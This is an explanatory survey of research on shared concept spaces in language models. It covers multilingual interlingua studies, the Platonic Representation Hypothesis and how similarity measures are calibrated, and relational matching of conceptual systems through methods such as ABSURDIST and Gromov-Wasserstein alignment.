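If languages share a concept space, a model should be able to translate by reading a sentence into that space and writing it out in another language. Twenty languages would require twenty ways of reading and twenty ways of writing, instead of 380 separate routines, one for each direction between each pair. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, tested three consequences of this idea, mostly on two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23.

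The first is that the model's ability in each language should predict how well it translates between them. They fitted the formula

*t*(S, T) = *a*·*l*(S) + *b*·*l*(T) + *c*

where *l* is the model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test in the source language S or the target language T. The translation score *t* is BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation has in common with a human one. Across 18 languages, the formula explained 74 per cent of the variation in translation quality for Llama and 51 per cent for Aya. Adding a term for the product of the two test scores raised Llama's figure by 0.2 percentage points and left Aya's unchanged.

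That extra term is a weak test because it can't represent a special link between particular languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. A better test gives each language one score as a source and another as a target. If the average BLEU is 25, translations from French are 2 points better than average and translations into Turkish are 5 points worse, the prediction for French to Turkish is 22. Such predictions explained 93 per cent of the variation for Llama and 88 per cent for Aya, leaving at most 7 and 12 per cent for effects of particular pairs. This doesn't prove that the languages share a mechanism, since a model could have separate routines whose quality depends on how much text it was trained on in each language.

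To get causal evidence, Brinton and colleagues looked for the attention heads that most influence translation. They tested all 56 directions between eight languages, and in Llama the most widely used heads ranked among the top 20 in every direction. They then replaced the outputs of the ten most helpful heads for a target language with their averages. This reduced translation quality about twice as much as doing the same to random heads from the same layers. It also made the models worse at telling right from wrong answers in multiple-choice questions that involved no translation, but had a smaller effect on judgements of grammar.

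In the third test, the researchers examined whether a model can improve its translation without further training on translations. They trained Llama on another 100 million tokens, mostly ordinary text in Xhosa, a South African language it translated poorly. Its BLEU score for Xhosa to English rose from 16.8 to 24.8. Training on paired Xhosa and English sentences instead raised it to 24.9. For a smaller Aya model, ordinary text produced 73 per cent of the gain from paired sentences. Once a model has a common space, ordinary text in a language is apparently enough to connect that language to it. The researchers acknowledge that the original training may still have needed some translated text to create the space.

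Function vectors, which carry a task from example prompts to new ones, provide further evidence of shared concepts. Laiyk and colleagues extracted these vectors from examples of English words translated into one language, such as Spanish. Adding such a vector moved the correct translation in each of the ten languages tested, including Hindi and Japanese, up the model's list of candidates. For "password", the words that gained most in one model included Italian, French, Spanish and Russian ones.

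The heads that supply these vectors also overlap across target languages. Of the ten most important for each language, eight were the same in Gemma 2 2B, seven in Llama 3.2 3B and six in Tiny Aya. However, all the examples translated from English, so some of the overlap may come from reading English words rather than from translation in general.

### What a second language does to the first

If languages share concepts, learning one language might change the concepts a model uses in another. Existing models differ in too many other ways to test this, so Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, trained 40 small models with the same design and the same source of English text. Some learned only English, and the rest also learned one of eight other languages, including Dutch and Chinese.

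The researchers measured where 1,000 English concepts lie along 50 contrasts, such as white versus red. A "wedding dress", for example, might lie closer to the white end in one model than in another. For each contrast, *u* is the direction from one end to the other, with length 1, and *x* is a concept's vector. The disagreement between models A and B is the average over all concepts of

|*x*_A·*u*_A − *x*_B·*u*_B|

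From this they subtracted the average difference between English-only models trained identically except for their random starting weights. If the wedding dress is at 2.0 in an English-only model and 1.4 in a bilingual one, the difference is 0.6. If English-only models differ from each other by 0.4 on average, the excess is 0.2.

The excess was above zero in all 32 comparisons. When the two models were trained on the same amount of English, the median excess was 0.16, or 0.18 if the English documents were different. It was larger when the researchers matched the total amount of training instead (0.53 and 0.32), but the bilingual models were then trained on only half as much English, which could itself cause differences. The lower figures are therefore the better estimate of the second language's effect.

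Rotating each pair of models into common coordinates leaves all lengths and angles within a model unchanged, so it could not have removed a difference on this measure, although the researchers stress that the differences remain afterwards. The differences were much smaller on other measures. In comparisons where the average excess along the contrasts was 0.386, it was 0.042 for the cosines between concepts and 0.015 for each concept's 25 nearest neighbours. The scales differ, but 0.042 is a small change for a cosine, which can range from −1 to 1. English concepts seem to have shifted along some contrasts while mostly keeping the same neighbours.

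This study may be evidence for shared concepts, although it first appears to count against them. If English had its own separate concepts, learning Chinese should barely affect them. The effect was also largest in the middle layers, where other studies locate the shared space. But the effect might instead come from fitting two languages into a small network, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Each bilingual model was also trained only once, on about 100 million tokens, and nobody checked whether the differences affect what the models write.

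### Identical, overlapping or shifted?

Martins and Dunn show that the vectors differ between languages. They trained a classifier to recognise 200 languages from the sentence activations of Llama 3.2 1B. It scored 0.91 out of 1 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88, even in the middle layers. They also compared the same sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In the layers they report in detail, 98 or 99 per cent of the sentences had activations closest to the average for their own language. They conclude that language is a major organising factor throughout the model.

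These results fit the idea of a consistent shift very well. Suppose a French sentence is at (5, 1) and its Spanish translation is at (5, −1), where the first number represents the meaning and the second the language. If the meanings of many sentences average out to zero, the French average is (0, 1) and the Spanish average is (0, −1). The French sentence is 5 away from the French average and about 5.4 away from the Spanish one, so the test classifies it as French, even though its meaning is stored exactly as in Spanish. The test could therefore classify every sentence correctly even in a model whose languages share all their concepts. Also, even if a classifier can identify the language from a layer, the model may not use that information there.

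Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence for a shift in *When Language Representations Interact*. In three models, they subtracted each word's vector from its translation's for all 28 pairs of eight European languages. For most pairs, the differences pointed in roughly the same direction from word to word, though the pattern was weaker for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish. Directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular, and the exceptions tended to involve related languages. However, these vectors came from the table of output words, where the model has to keep languages apart. Steering along the directions changed word probabilities but gave only limited control over the text the models wrote.

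The representation of a common noun can be approximated well as a concept part that is nearly the same in every well-represented language, plus a language part that shifts all words in a similar way. Averaging across languages works because the concept parts agree, and the classifier can still identify the language from the language part. The approximation is least reliable for rare words, for languages with little training text and for words such as "avocat", which combine meanings that other languages express with separate words. Languages share many, but not all, of the heads and circuits that process concepts.

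## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same relations among concepts?

Languages share concepts inside a single multilingual model, where one training process set all the weights. Models trained by different teams don't share a training process. If two of them still place DOG close to WOLF and far from CAR, something in their data or tasks must have produced those relations in each model separately.

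### Why coordinates cannot be compared

Suppose two networks each represent three concepts in a layer with two neurons:

| Concept | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) |
| wolf | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| car | (−3, 4) | (−4, −3) |

Network B's vector for dog is the same as network A's vector for car, so comparing coordinates would pair the wrong concepts. But the cosines within each network are identical: 0.96 for dog and wolf, 0.28 for wolf and car, and 0 for dog and car. B's vectors are A's vectors turned by 90 degrees. B's next layer can undo the turn, so the two networks can produce the same outputs, and the random starting weights influence which version training reaches. If B had three neurons instead of two, we could not compute a cosine between its vectors and A's.

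A similarity matrix avoids the problem because each entry compares two vectors from the same network. Two networks' matrices can still differ, because stretching a space along one axis changes the distances in it, and the next layer can undo a stretch as well as a turn. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trained pairs of very simple networks to compress and rebuild data. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs agreed closely on distances or on neighbours, however much data they had. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs reliably agreed closely from 4,096 examples. Image classifiers agreed more than expected. After training on 250,000 pictures, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours even without the penalty.

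### Three measures of agreement

Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis in neuroscience in 2008. It compares two systems by building a matrix of similarities between concepts for each, listing each pair's entry once, and correlating the two lists. Du and colleagues used this method to compare models' answers with their activations for 48 objects.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), from Kornblith and colleagues in 2019, starts from a matrix *K* of the products of all pairs of vectors within a network, after shifting the vectors so that their average is zero. It then treats the two networks' matrices as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine between them:

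CKA = Σ (*K*_A)ᵢⱼ(*K*_B)ᵢⱼ / (‖*K*_A‖ ‖*K*_B‖)

The result is 1 if one representation is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other.

Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores exact distances. For each of *n* items, we find the *k* items closest to it in each network, *N*_A(*i*) and *N*_B(*i*), and calculate the average share that the two sets have in common:

overlap = (1/*nk*) Σ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)|

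Suppose three networks arrange six concepts along a line, and *k* is 1:

| Network | dog | wolf | car | van | cup | mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 13 |

Every concept has the same nearest neighbour in A as in B, so their overlap is 1. In C, the mug's nearest neighbour is the van instead of the cup, so C's overlap with A is 5/6, or 0.83. CKA, however, is higher for A and C (0.88) than for A and B (0.25), because the vehicles and the crockery have changed places between A and B.

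### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. To test it, they gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture and its caption, they compared the ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with the ten nearest in a language model and counted how many matched. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

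The hypothesis is stronger than this evidence supports. Shi and colleagues point out that every distance between items is the same across the hypothesis's idealised learners, whereas the test only checks which items are neighbours. Networks A and B above would get a perfect score on it. Agreement is also low. When Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison on 256 captioned photographs from another collection, a typical pair of vision and language models shared 9 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 4 per cent expected by chance.

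With 16,384 photographs, the overlap fell to 0.85 per cent. Koepke and colleagues (2026) took a similar fall as a sign that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues reply that the test itself accounts for at least part of the fall. Ten neighbours are 4 per cent of the small collection but 0.06 per cent of the large one, so the larger test requires much finer distinctions. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of photographs, the overlap stayed roughly stable. Both readings imply that vision and language models agree better about which scenes are broadly alike than about the closest matches. By contrast, language models that differed only in their random starting weights kept nearly the same overlap at every collection size.

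There is also some evidence that networks converge during training. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. They built world models on several existing vision networks and tracked each model's neighbour overlap with one reference model. In most environments, two models built on transformers that had been trained in quite different ways moved closer to the reference, but the model built on ResNet, an older convolutional network, stayed far from it. Sharing a task was apparently not enough to make that model converge with the reference.

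### How size inflates the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger networks can score higher without being more alike.

Layer width can make unrelated networks look similar. If a layer has many more neurons than there are inputs, random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so every network's matrix of similarities between inputs has large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. For unrelated representations, CKA grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs, a ratio that reached 8 in this test. Neighbour overlap has a chance level of *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width, which is about 1 per cent for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

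Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer networks allow 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, *s*.
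2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer. Calculate all the scores again and keep the highest.
3. Repeat the second step many times, for example 200.
4. Sort these scores together with *s* and find the value at the 95th percentile, *τ*.
5. Report (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or 0 if *s* is below *τ*.

Suppose a small network has a score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, and a large one has a score of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.60. Both have a calibrated score of 0.25, so the apparent gain from size disappears.

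Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same captioned pictures as Huh and colleagues. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Correlations for other global measures fell similarly, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to nearby items showed no agreement after calibration, so the models did not agree on short distances either. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbours. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

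### Is the difference between local and global, or between structure and distance?

Neighbour overlap differs from CKA in two ways, because it is local rather than global and it ignores exact distances. Either difference could explain why one measure still shows agreement after calibration and the other mostly does not. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) makes this objection and tests a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. The measure finds each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length, and counts the links that two networks' trees share.

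In the six-concept example, A's tree runs dog–wolf–car–van–cup–mug and B's runs dog–wolf–cup–mug–car–van. The two trees share three of five links, an overlap of 0.6. In the real models, this overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs after calibration, and it was generally higher for more capable models.

You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour less credit the more its length differed between the two networks:

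weight = exp(−|log *D*_A − log *D*_B| / *t*)

Here *D*_A and *D*_B are the two lengths, rescaled to make the networks comparable, and *t* sets how much difference to tolerate. For lengths that differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 when *t* is 1, 0.39 when *t* is 0.1 and almost zero when *t* is 0.01. At these three settings, neighbour overlap kept 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its original value, and tree overlap kept 83, 35 and 6 per cent. The increase with capability also flattened, which is more informative because a stricter rule inevitably causes some loss of overlap. On this account, networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

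The global half of that conclusion is weak, because comparing the trees mostly measures nearest-neighbour overlap again. Shi and colleagues note that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. All three links that A and B share are of this kind, as were about 88 per cent of the shared links in the vision and language models they studied. There were more of the remaining shared links than chance would predict, but their number did not clearly increase with model size.

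### Does the calibration remove too much?

In October, Shi and colleagues also argued that the loss of the CKA trend may come from calibrating the highest score across pairs of layers. CKA's chance level varies by layer and is higher where activations spread over many directions. The threshold follows the pair of layers with the highest chance level, and that pair may not be the one with the best score.

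Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, and another scores 0.45 with a chance level of 0.40. The best score is 0.50 and the threshold is about 0.40, so the calibrated score is 0.17. Calibrating the best pair on its own would give 0.44. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level is the same in every layer.

The study tested four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between model size and the best CKA score, averaged over the vision models.

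| Model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held only in Pythia, where the raw scores grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers chose the middle or last layer in advance, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

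This objection to the calibration is fair, but it does not establish global convergence. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. Shi and colleagues also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it reversed the trend.

They also tested the effect of clipping extreme activation values, which Huh and colleagues do before comparing models. Without clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The local result has survived every form of calibration so far, but it also depends on how researchers prepare the activations.

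### Comparing 1,036 concepts across language models

Pictures and captions show whole scenes, so they only indirectly test whether networks share individual concepts. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) compared individual concepts directly. They chose 1,036 concepts relevant to AI safety and paired each with an opposite, such as compassion with cruelty. The opposite helps define a concept's direction, so contrasting "calm" with "anxious" gives a different direction from contrasting it with all other emotions.

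Two language models wrote 1,000 short stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres, about 2 million in total. Matched stories had the same characters and opening situation. The researchers ran the stories through several other models and computed each concept's vector as a difference in means.

The vectors pass some of the tests for a concept. Vectors computed from two separate halves of the stories had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other. For every pair, the vectors picked out real conversations or web pages that a language model judged to be examples. Steering made the models' text express the intended side, scoring about 1.2 out of 2 on a measure that also counted relevance and fluency.

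Scherbakov and colleagues compared models by giving each concept a similarity profile, a list of its cosines with the other 1,035 concepts. In Qwen3-8B, for example, "warmth versus coldness" has a cosine of 0.94 with "empathy versus indifference" and 0.85 with "care versus harm". The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between each concept's profiles in Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The median over all concepts was 0.987, and nine in ten were above 0.967. Correlations were lowest for concepts about procedure, such as finding an exact solution instead of an approximate one (0.868), while "active listening" exceeded 0.994.

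A few broad contrasts may account for much of this similarity. Six directions account for about two thirds of the typical concept vector's squared length, and closely matching directions appear in all three models. The largest separates good from bad, with earning trust at one end and exploitation at the other. Two models that shared these six contrasts would have very similar profiles even if they differed on finer distinctions.

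The models are much less similar in the words their concept vectors promote. Each model's own output table shows which 20 words a concept's vector promotes most. Overlap between two models' lists was measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined. It averaged 0.028, compared with 0.001 for unrelated concepts. That average is equivalent to about one shared word per pair of lists (1/39, or 0.026). For "instant gratification", all three models' lists include "immediate", but Qwen's also includes "hurry" and Gemma's includes "cepat", Indonesian for "fast".

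Part of the gap arises because the lists contain word fragments and several languages. Comparing only English content words, and counting different forms of a word as the same, raised the overlap to 0.055, compared with 0.004 expected by chance. Concepts with more similar profiles did not have more similar word lists. It would therefore be hard to match concepts between these models by their promoted words, although the relations among the concepts are nearly the same.

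### The same stories for every model

All three models processed the same stories, so their agreement might partly reflect the stories. If stories about compassion and stories about empathy share many words, any system that tracks vocabulary will place the two close together, even if it has no concept of either.

Vocabulary distinguishes the stories very well. In the English stories about admitting or hiding a mistake, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories in which someone admits it and in none of those in which someone hides it. Scherbakov and colleagues built a classifier that saw only counts of words and two-word phrases, and tested it on stories it had not been trained on. Its median AUROC was 0.986. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random story from one side above a random story from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ignoring common function words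 such as "the" and "to" lowered the median only to 0.984.

The researchers tested whether the vectors depend on such words by choosing ten concept pairs and replacing the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns, so that "survival" might become "place". They then recalculated the vectors in Qwen3-8B. Eight of the ten new vectors had cosines between 0.94 and 0.98 with the originals. The vector for "universalism" had a cosine of 0.91, and the one for "utilitarian push" only 0.78. Replacing 60 other words left every vector with a cosine of 0.98 or above.

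So for most of these pairs, the vector does not depend on a handful of telltale words. But removing "sorry" may leave "regret" and many weaker clues, which a vector could still summarise. The control also covered only ten of the 1,036 pairs, in English and in one model. It shows that directions within Qwen3-8B mostly survive the removal of these words, but not that the agreement between models would. A more direct check would build a similarity matrix from the word counts alone and test how well it predicts the models' matrices.

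Another test would give each model different stories. The choice of writer matters, because within a single model, vectors from one writer's stories had a median cosine of only about 0.87 with vectors from the other's. If Qwen's vectors came from one writer and Llama's from the other, their profiles might still agree closely, but the agreement would probably be lower than 0.987.

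## How can concepts be matched by their relations alone?

Relational matching pairs the concepts in one model with those in another so that the relations among them agree as closely as possible. Suppose someone deleted the names of the 1,036 concepts in one of the language models that Scherbakov and colleagues compared. The relations among the concepts are nearly the same in every model, so one could try to recover the names by matching the concepts to those in a model that still has them.

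### Analogy as a mapping of relations

The standard account of analogy is structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983. In this theory, an analogy pairs the objects of one domain with those of another so that the relations among them carry over. When we compare an atom to the solar system, the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electrons to the planets. The sun attracts the planets and is heavier than they are, and the planets revolve around it. The same relations hold between the nucleus and the electrons. Properties of single objects don't have to carry over, so the analogy doesn't imply that the nucleus is yellow. Gentner added that people prefer to carry over connected relations, such as attraction causing revolution, rather than isolated ones, such as the sun being hotter than the planets.

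The theory compares relations only with other relations, so the two domains need nothing else in common. The parallelogram rule also requires all the vectors to be in the same space, because it adds and subtracts them.

Computer models of structure mapping usually start from a description of each domain in labelled relations, such as "attracts" or "revolves around". Hidden layers have no such descriptions, but we can always compute a similarity matrix, which contains a single unlabelled relation. Goldstone and Rogosky deliberately used only this minimal information. A German–English bilingual could rate how similar "cat", "lion" and "shark" are to one another, and separately rate "Katze", "Löwe" and "Hai", without being able to describe the structure of any of these concepts. If these ratings are enough to match "cat" to "Katze", richer descriptions should improve the matching.

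### Can people with different beliefs share a concept?

Goldstone and Rogosky also wanted to answer an objection that the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised in 1992 to the conceptual web account. This account says that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. If a concept's content depends on the whole web, any difference between two people's webs could change it. No two people share all the same beliefs, so perhaps no more than one person has ever had a thought about the colour red. The same problem arises for one person at different times.

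In 1998, Fodor rejected the reply that the webs only have to be similar. Suppose two people's concepts of George Washington are similar because they share many beliefs about him. If they hold the same beliefs, then some of their thoughts have identical content, and the account still relies on identity. If their beliefs are only similar, we still have to explain what makes them similar.

Goldstone and Rogosky respond that communication requires corresponding concepts, not identical ones. In their example, Joan believes that mushrooms grow from spores and John believes that they grow from seeds. Their MUSHROOM concepts still correspond if they play equivalent roles in the two conceptual systems. Correspondence is stricter than similarity. John's ALLIGATOR may be similar to Joan's CROCODILE, but the two do not correspond, because the role of John's own CROCODILE is a better match. We find correspondences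 by comparing the distances between concepts in Joan's system with those in John's, so we do not need to start from shared beliefs.

This is a good answer to how an observer could tell which concepts correspond, but it doesn't show that corresponding concepts have the same content. The two "water" concepts in Putnam's twin-earth story would correspond perfectly, though they refer to different substances, and Goldstone and Rogosky accept that a match does not reveal what either concept means. They also assume that a distance of 2 means the same in both systems, and a follower of Fodor could ask what justifies this assumption.

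### Matching three concepts

Suppose one system contains dog, cat and truck, and another contains three unnamed concepts, *u*, *v* and *w*. The distances are:

| First system | Distance | Second system | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 2 | *w*–*v* | 2.1 |
| dog–truck | 7 | *w*–*u* | 6.8 |
| cat–truck | 8 | *v*–*u* | 8.3 |

To score a pairing, we take each distance in the first system, subtract the distance between the two counterparts, square the result and add everything up:

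mismatch = Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)²

where *k* is the counterpart of *i*, and *l* is the counterpart of *j*. If dog goes with *w*, cat with *v* and truck with *u*, the mismatch is (2 − 2.1)² + (7 − 6.8)² + (8 − 8.3)² = 0.14. There are six possible pairings:

| dog | cat | truck | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | *v* | *u* | 0.14 |
| *v* | *w* | *u* | 3.14 |
| *w* | *u* | *v* | 47.14 |
| *u* | *w* | *v* | 59.54 |
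| *v* | *u* | *w* | 65.14 |
| *u* | *v* | *w* | 74.54 |

The best pairing is the one with the smallest mismatch. The second-best swaps dog and cat, and the other four, which all match truck with an animal, have much larger mismatches. Truck is easy to identify because it is far from both animals. Only the difference between 7 and 8 distinguishes dog from cat, so a little more noise could swap them.

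If dog and cat were both 7.5 from truck, exchanging them would change nothing in the first system, and the top two pairings would both have a mismatch of 1.14. More precise measurements of the second system would not help choose between them, because dog and cat would have exactly the same relations in the first.

Larger systems can have ties too. If language models spaced the months evenly around a circle, we could match one model's circle to another's by starting at any of the twelve months and going in either direction, so 24 pairings would fit equally well. Knowing which point on the second circle matches January on the first would leave two pairings, one for each direction. Knowing the match for a second month would leave only one, unless that month was July, which is directly opposite January and so has the same match in both directions.

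### Support and inhibition

Checking every pairing soon becomes impractical, since ten concepts have about 3.6 million pairings and 15 have about 1.3 trillion. Goldstone and Rogosky's algorithm, ABSURDIST, works on all the possible matches at once. (The name stands for "Aligning Between Systems Using Relations Derived Inside Systems for Translation".) Each possible match, such as dog–*w*, has an activation between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly the algorithm currently favours it. All activations start near 0.5, and the algorithm then repeats three steps:

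1. Support. A match gains support from other matches that are consistent with it. For dog–*w*, the algorithm takes every match between another concept *r* in the first system and another concept *y* in the second, and multiplies its activation by exp(−|*D*(dog, *r*) − *D*′(*w*, *y*)|), which is 1 when the two distances are equal and close to 0 when they are very different. It adds up the results and divides by one less than the number of concepts in the smaller system.
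2. Inhibition. Matches compete if they use the same concept. For dog–*w*, the inhibition is the average activation of all other matches that involve dog or *w*.
3. Update. The net input is 0.4 times the support minus 0.6 times the inhibition. If it is positive, the activation *C* becomes *C* + net × (1 − *C*). If it is negative, the activation becomes *C* + net × *C*. Either way, *C* stays between 0 and 1.

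In the three-concept example, dog–*w* gets most of its support from two comparisons. The dog–cat distance is close to the *w*–*v* distance (a score of 0.90), and the dog–truck distance is close to the *w*–*u* distance (0.82). With total support of 0.43 and inhibition of 0.5, the net input is −0.13, and the activation falls from 0.5 to 0.44. Dog–*v* has only 0.30 support, because the distances 7 and 8.3 are not very close, and its activation falls to 0.41.

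Every match loses strength in this first cycle, but the wrong ones lose more. As the wrong matches weaken, they inhibit dog–*w* less and support one another less. Within a few dozen cycles, dog–*w* receives positive net input and its activation starts rising towards 1, while that of dog–*v* eventually sinks towards 0. Goldstone and Rogosky ran 4,000 cycles and accepted every match that finished above 0.55.

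The two systems do not have to be the same size or contain the same concepts. In one test, each system had four concepts, but only three had a good counterpart in the other, as if Joan knew about truffles and John about morels. The algorithm paired the three and left the fourth in each system unmatched.

### Why more concepts can make matching easier

To test the algorithm, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random in a square. They copied the points to make a second system and moved each copy slightly. When the typical shift was 0.3 per cent of the square's width along each axis, the algorithm matched every point correctly in fewer than half of the trials with three points. It did so in 74 per cent of trials with five points and 92 per cent with fifteen.

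Larger systems can be easier to match, even though their points are more crowded and there are more opportunities for mistakes. This is because each point has more distances to identify it: two in a system of three points, and fourteen in a system of fifteen. Two points may happen to have similar distances to one neighbour, but they are unlikely to have similar distances to all of them.

Relations among the other concepts also help. In another test, two of five points had the same four distances to the others, but in a different order, so they could not be told apart by a list of distances alone. The algorithm still matched them correctly every time. Once it had begun to identify their neighbours, it could check which distance belonged to which neighbour. The symmetrical dog and cat are harder to match because they are equally far from the same truck.

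The algorithm matches all the points more often in larger systems only when the noise is low. When the shift was 0.6 per cent, it did so in 23 per cent of trials with three points and 17 per cent of trials with fifteen. Guessing would succeed once in six trials with three points and once in 1.3 trillion with fifteen, so the algorithm still beat chance by a much wider margin in the larger systems. But real systems of concepts probably differ by much more than 0.6 per cent.

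### What one known pair adds

If we know that two concepts correspond, we can set the activation of that match to 1 at the start. With fifteen points and a shift of 0.6 per cent, the algorithm found 31 per cent of the correct matches when given no known matches. Giving it one known match raised this well above 35.6 per cent, the most it could have reached if the known match had corrected only itself. The improvement was larger because the known match supported every match consistent with it, and these supported others in turn.

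This result is one reason Goldstone and Rogosky think the web account and external grounding strengthen each other. A known pair is information from outside the web, such as two people using the same word or pointing at the same thing. The more relations a system contains, the more each known pair helps to match the other concepts. In another simulation, they combined relations with a direct comparison of the points' positions, which stood for perceptible properties such as size and brightness. Using both gave better matches than using either alone, even though the total weight stayed the same. Combining the two accounts makes the web account less ambitious, since relations would only have to contribute to a concept's meaning, not determine all of it.

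### Gromov-Wasserstein matching

Most recent work searches directly for the pairing with the smallest mismatch. The Gromov-Wasserstein method makes the search more manageable by allowing a concept to have several partial counterparts. A table Γ, called a transport plan, gives the strength Γᵢₖ of the match between concept *i* in the first system and concept *k* in the second. When each system has *n* concepts, every row and column usually has to add up to 1/*n*. The objective is

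GW = min over Γ of Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

with the sum running over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. It is the same squared mismatch as before, weighted by how strongly the plan matches *i* with *k* and *j* with *l*. For the right pairing of dog, cat and truck, each of the three matches has a strength of 1/3 and the objective is 0.03. For the pairing that exchanges dog and cat, it is 0.70.

Suppose a search starts at the second of these plans, where the objective is 0.70, and tries to improve it in small steps. The plan halfway to the right answer divides dog equally between *w* and *v*, and does the same with cat. Its objective is 1.30, because it partly sends dog and cat to the same point even though they are 2 apart. Any small step toward the right answer raises the objective, so the search can stay at 0.70 and never reach 0.03. This stopping point is called a local optimum, and larger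 problems can have many of them.

The usual remedy is to search many times from different starting points and keep the plan with the lowest mismatch. Researchers often also add an entropy term to the objective, which favours plans that spread each concept over several counterparts and makes the search easier. Neither remedy guarantees finding the best plan.

### Matching colours

Kawakita and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, tested the method on 93 colours. On a scale from 0 to 7, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness had rated how different the two colours in a pair looked. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old, to rate the same pairs from the numerical codes that computers use for colours. For comparison, they calculated the distances between the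 colours in two standard colour spaces: RGB, which describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, and LAB, which is designed so that distances reflect how different colours look to people.

For each comparison, they ran 500 searches with different starting plans and different weights on the entropy term. They used the colours' identities only afterwards, to count how many had found their true counterparts. The table compares each system with people who have typical colour vision:

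| System | Correlation of similarity matrices | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Guessing would match about 1 per cent of the colours correctly. The correlations differ much less than the matching rates because calculating a correlation requires already knowing which colours correspond. The correlation can be high if two systems agree only that reds are unlike blues, but correct matching requires distinguishing each shade from its neighbours. GPT-3.5's mistakes mostly paired similar colours, so its broad arrangement was roughly right but its details were not.

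The matching rate exaggerates some differences. Colours form something close to a circle, so a search that matched every colour to the next one along would score zero even if the two circles were almost identical. A rate of 4.3 per cent therefore does not show that LAB is nearly useless as a description of how people see colours, especially as its correlation was only 0.06 below GPT-4's.

The experiment compared people's ratings with the models' ratings, but the models' hidden layers may arrange colours differently from their ratings. Kawakita and colleagues could not test this because they had no access to GPT-4's activation vectors. They also note that the participants came from an English-speaking region and that the models had probably learned mainly from English text, which may have improved the match.

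### Matching words with pictures

Colours are a small and orderly set, but in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019), Roads and Love asked whether relations could link ordinary words to the things they name. This might help explain how children learn so many words with so little instruction. They built one system from text, where two words are similar if they appear in similar contexts, and another from about 9 million photographs, where two kinds of object are similar if they tend to appear alongside the same things. The systems shared 434 concepts.

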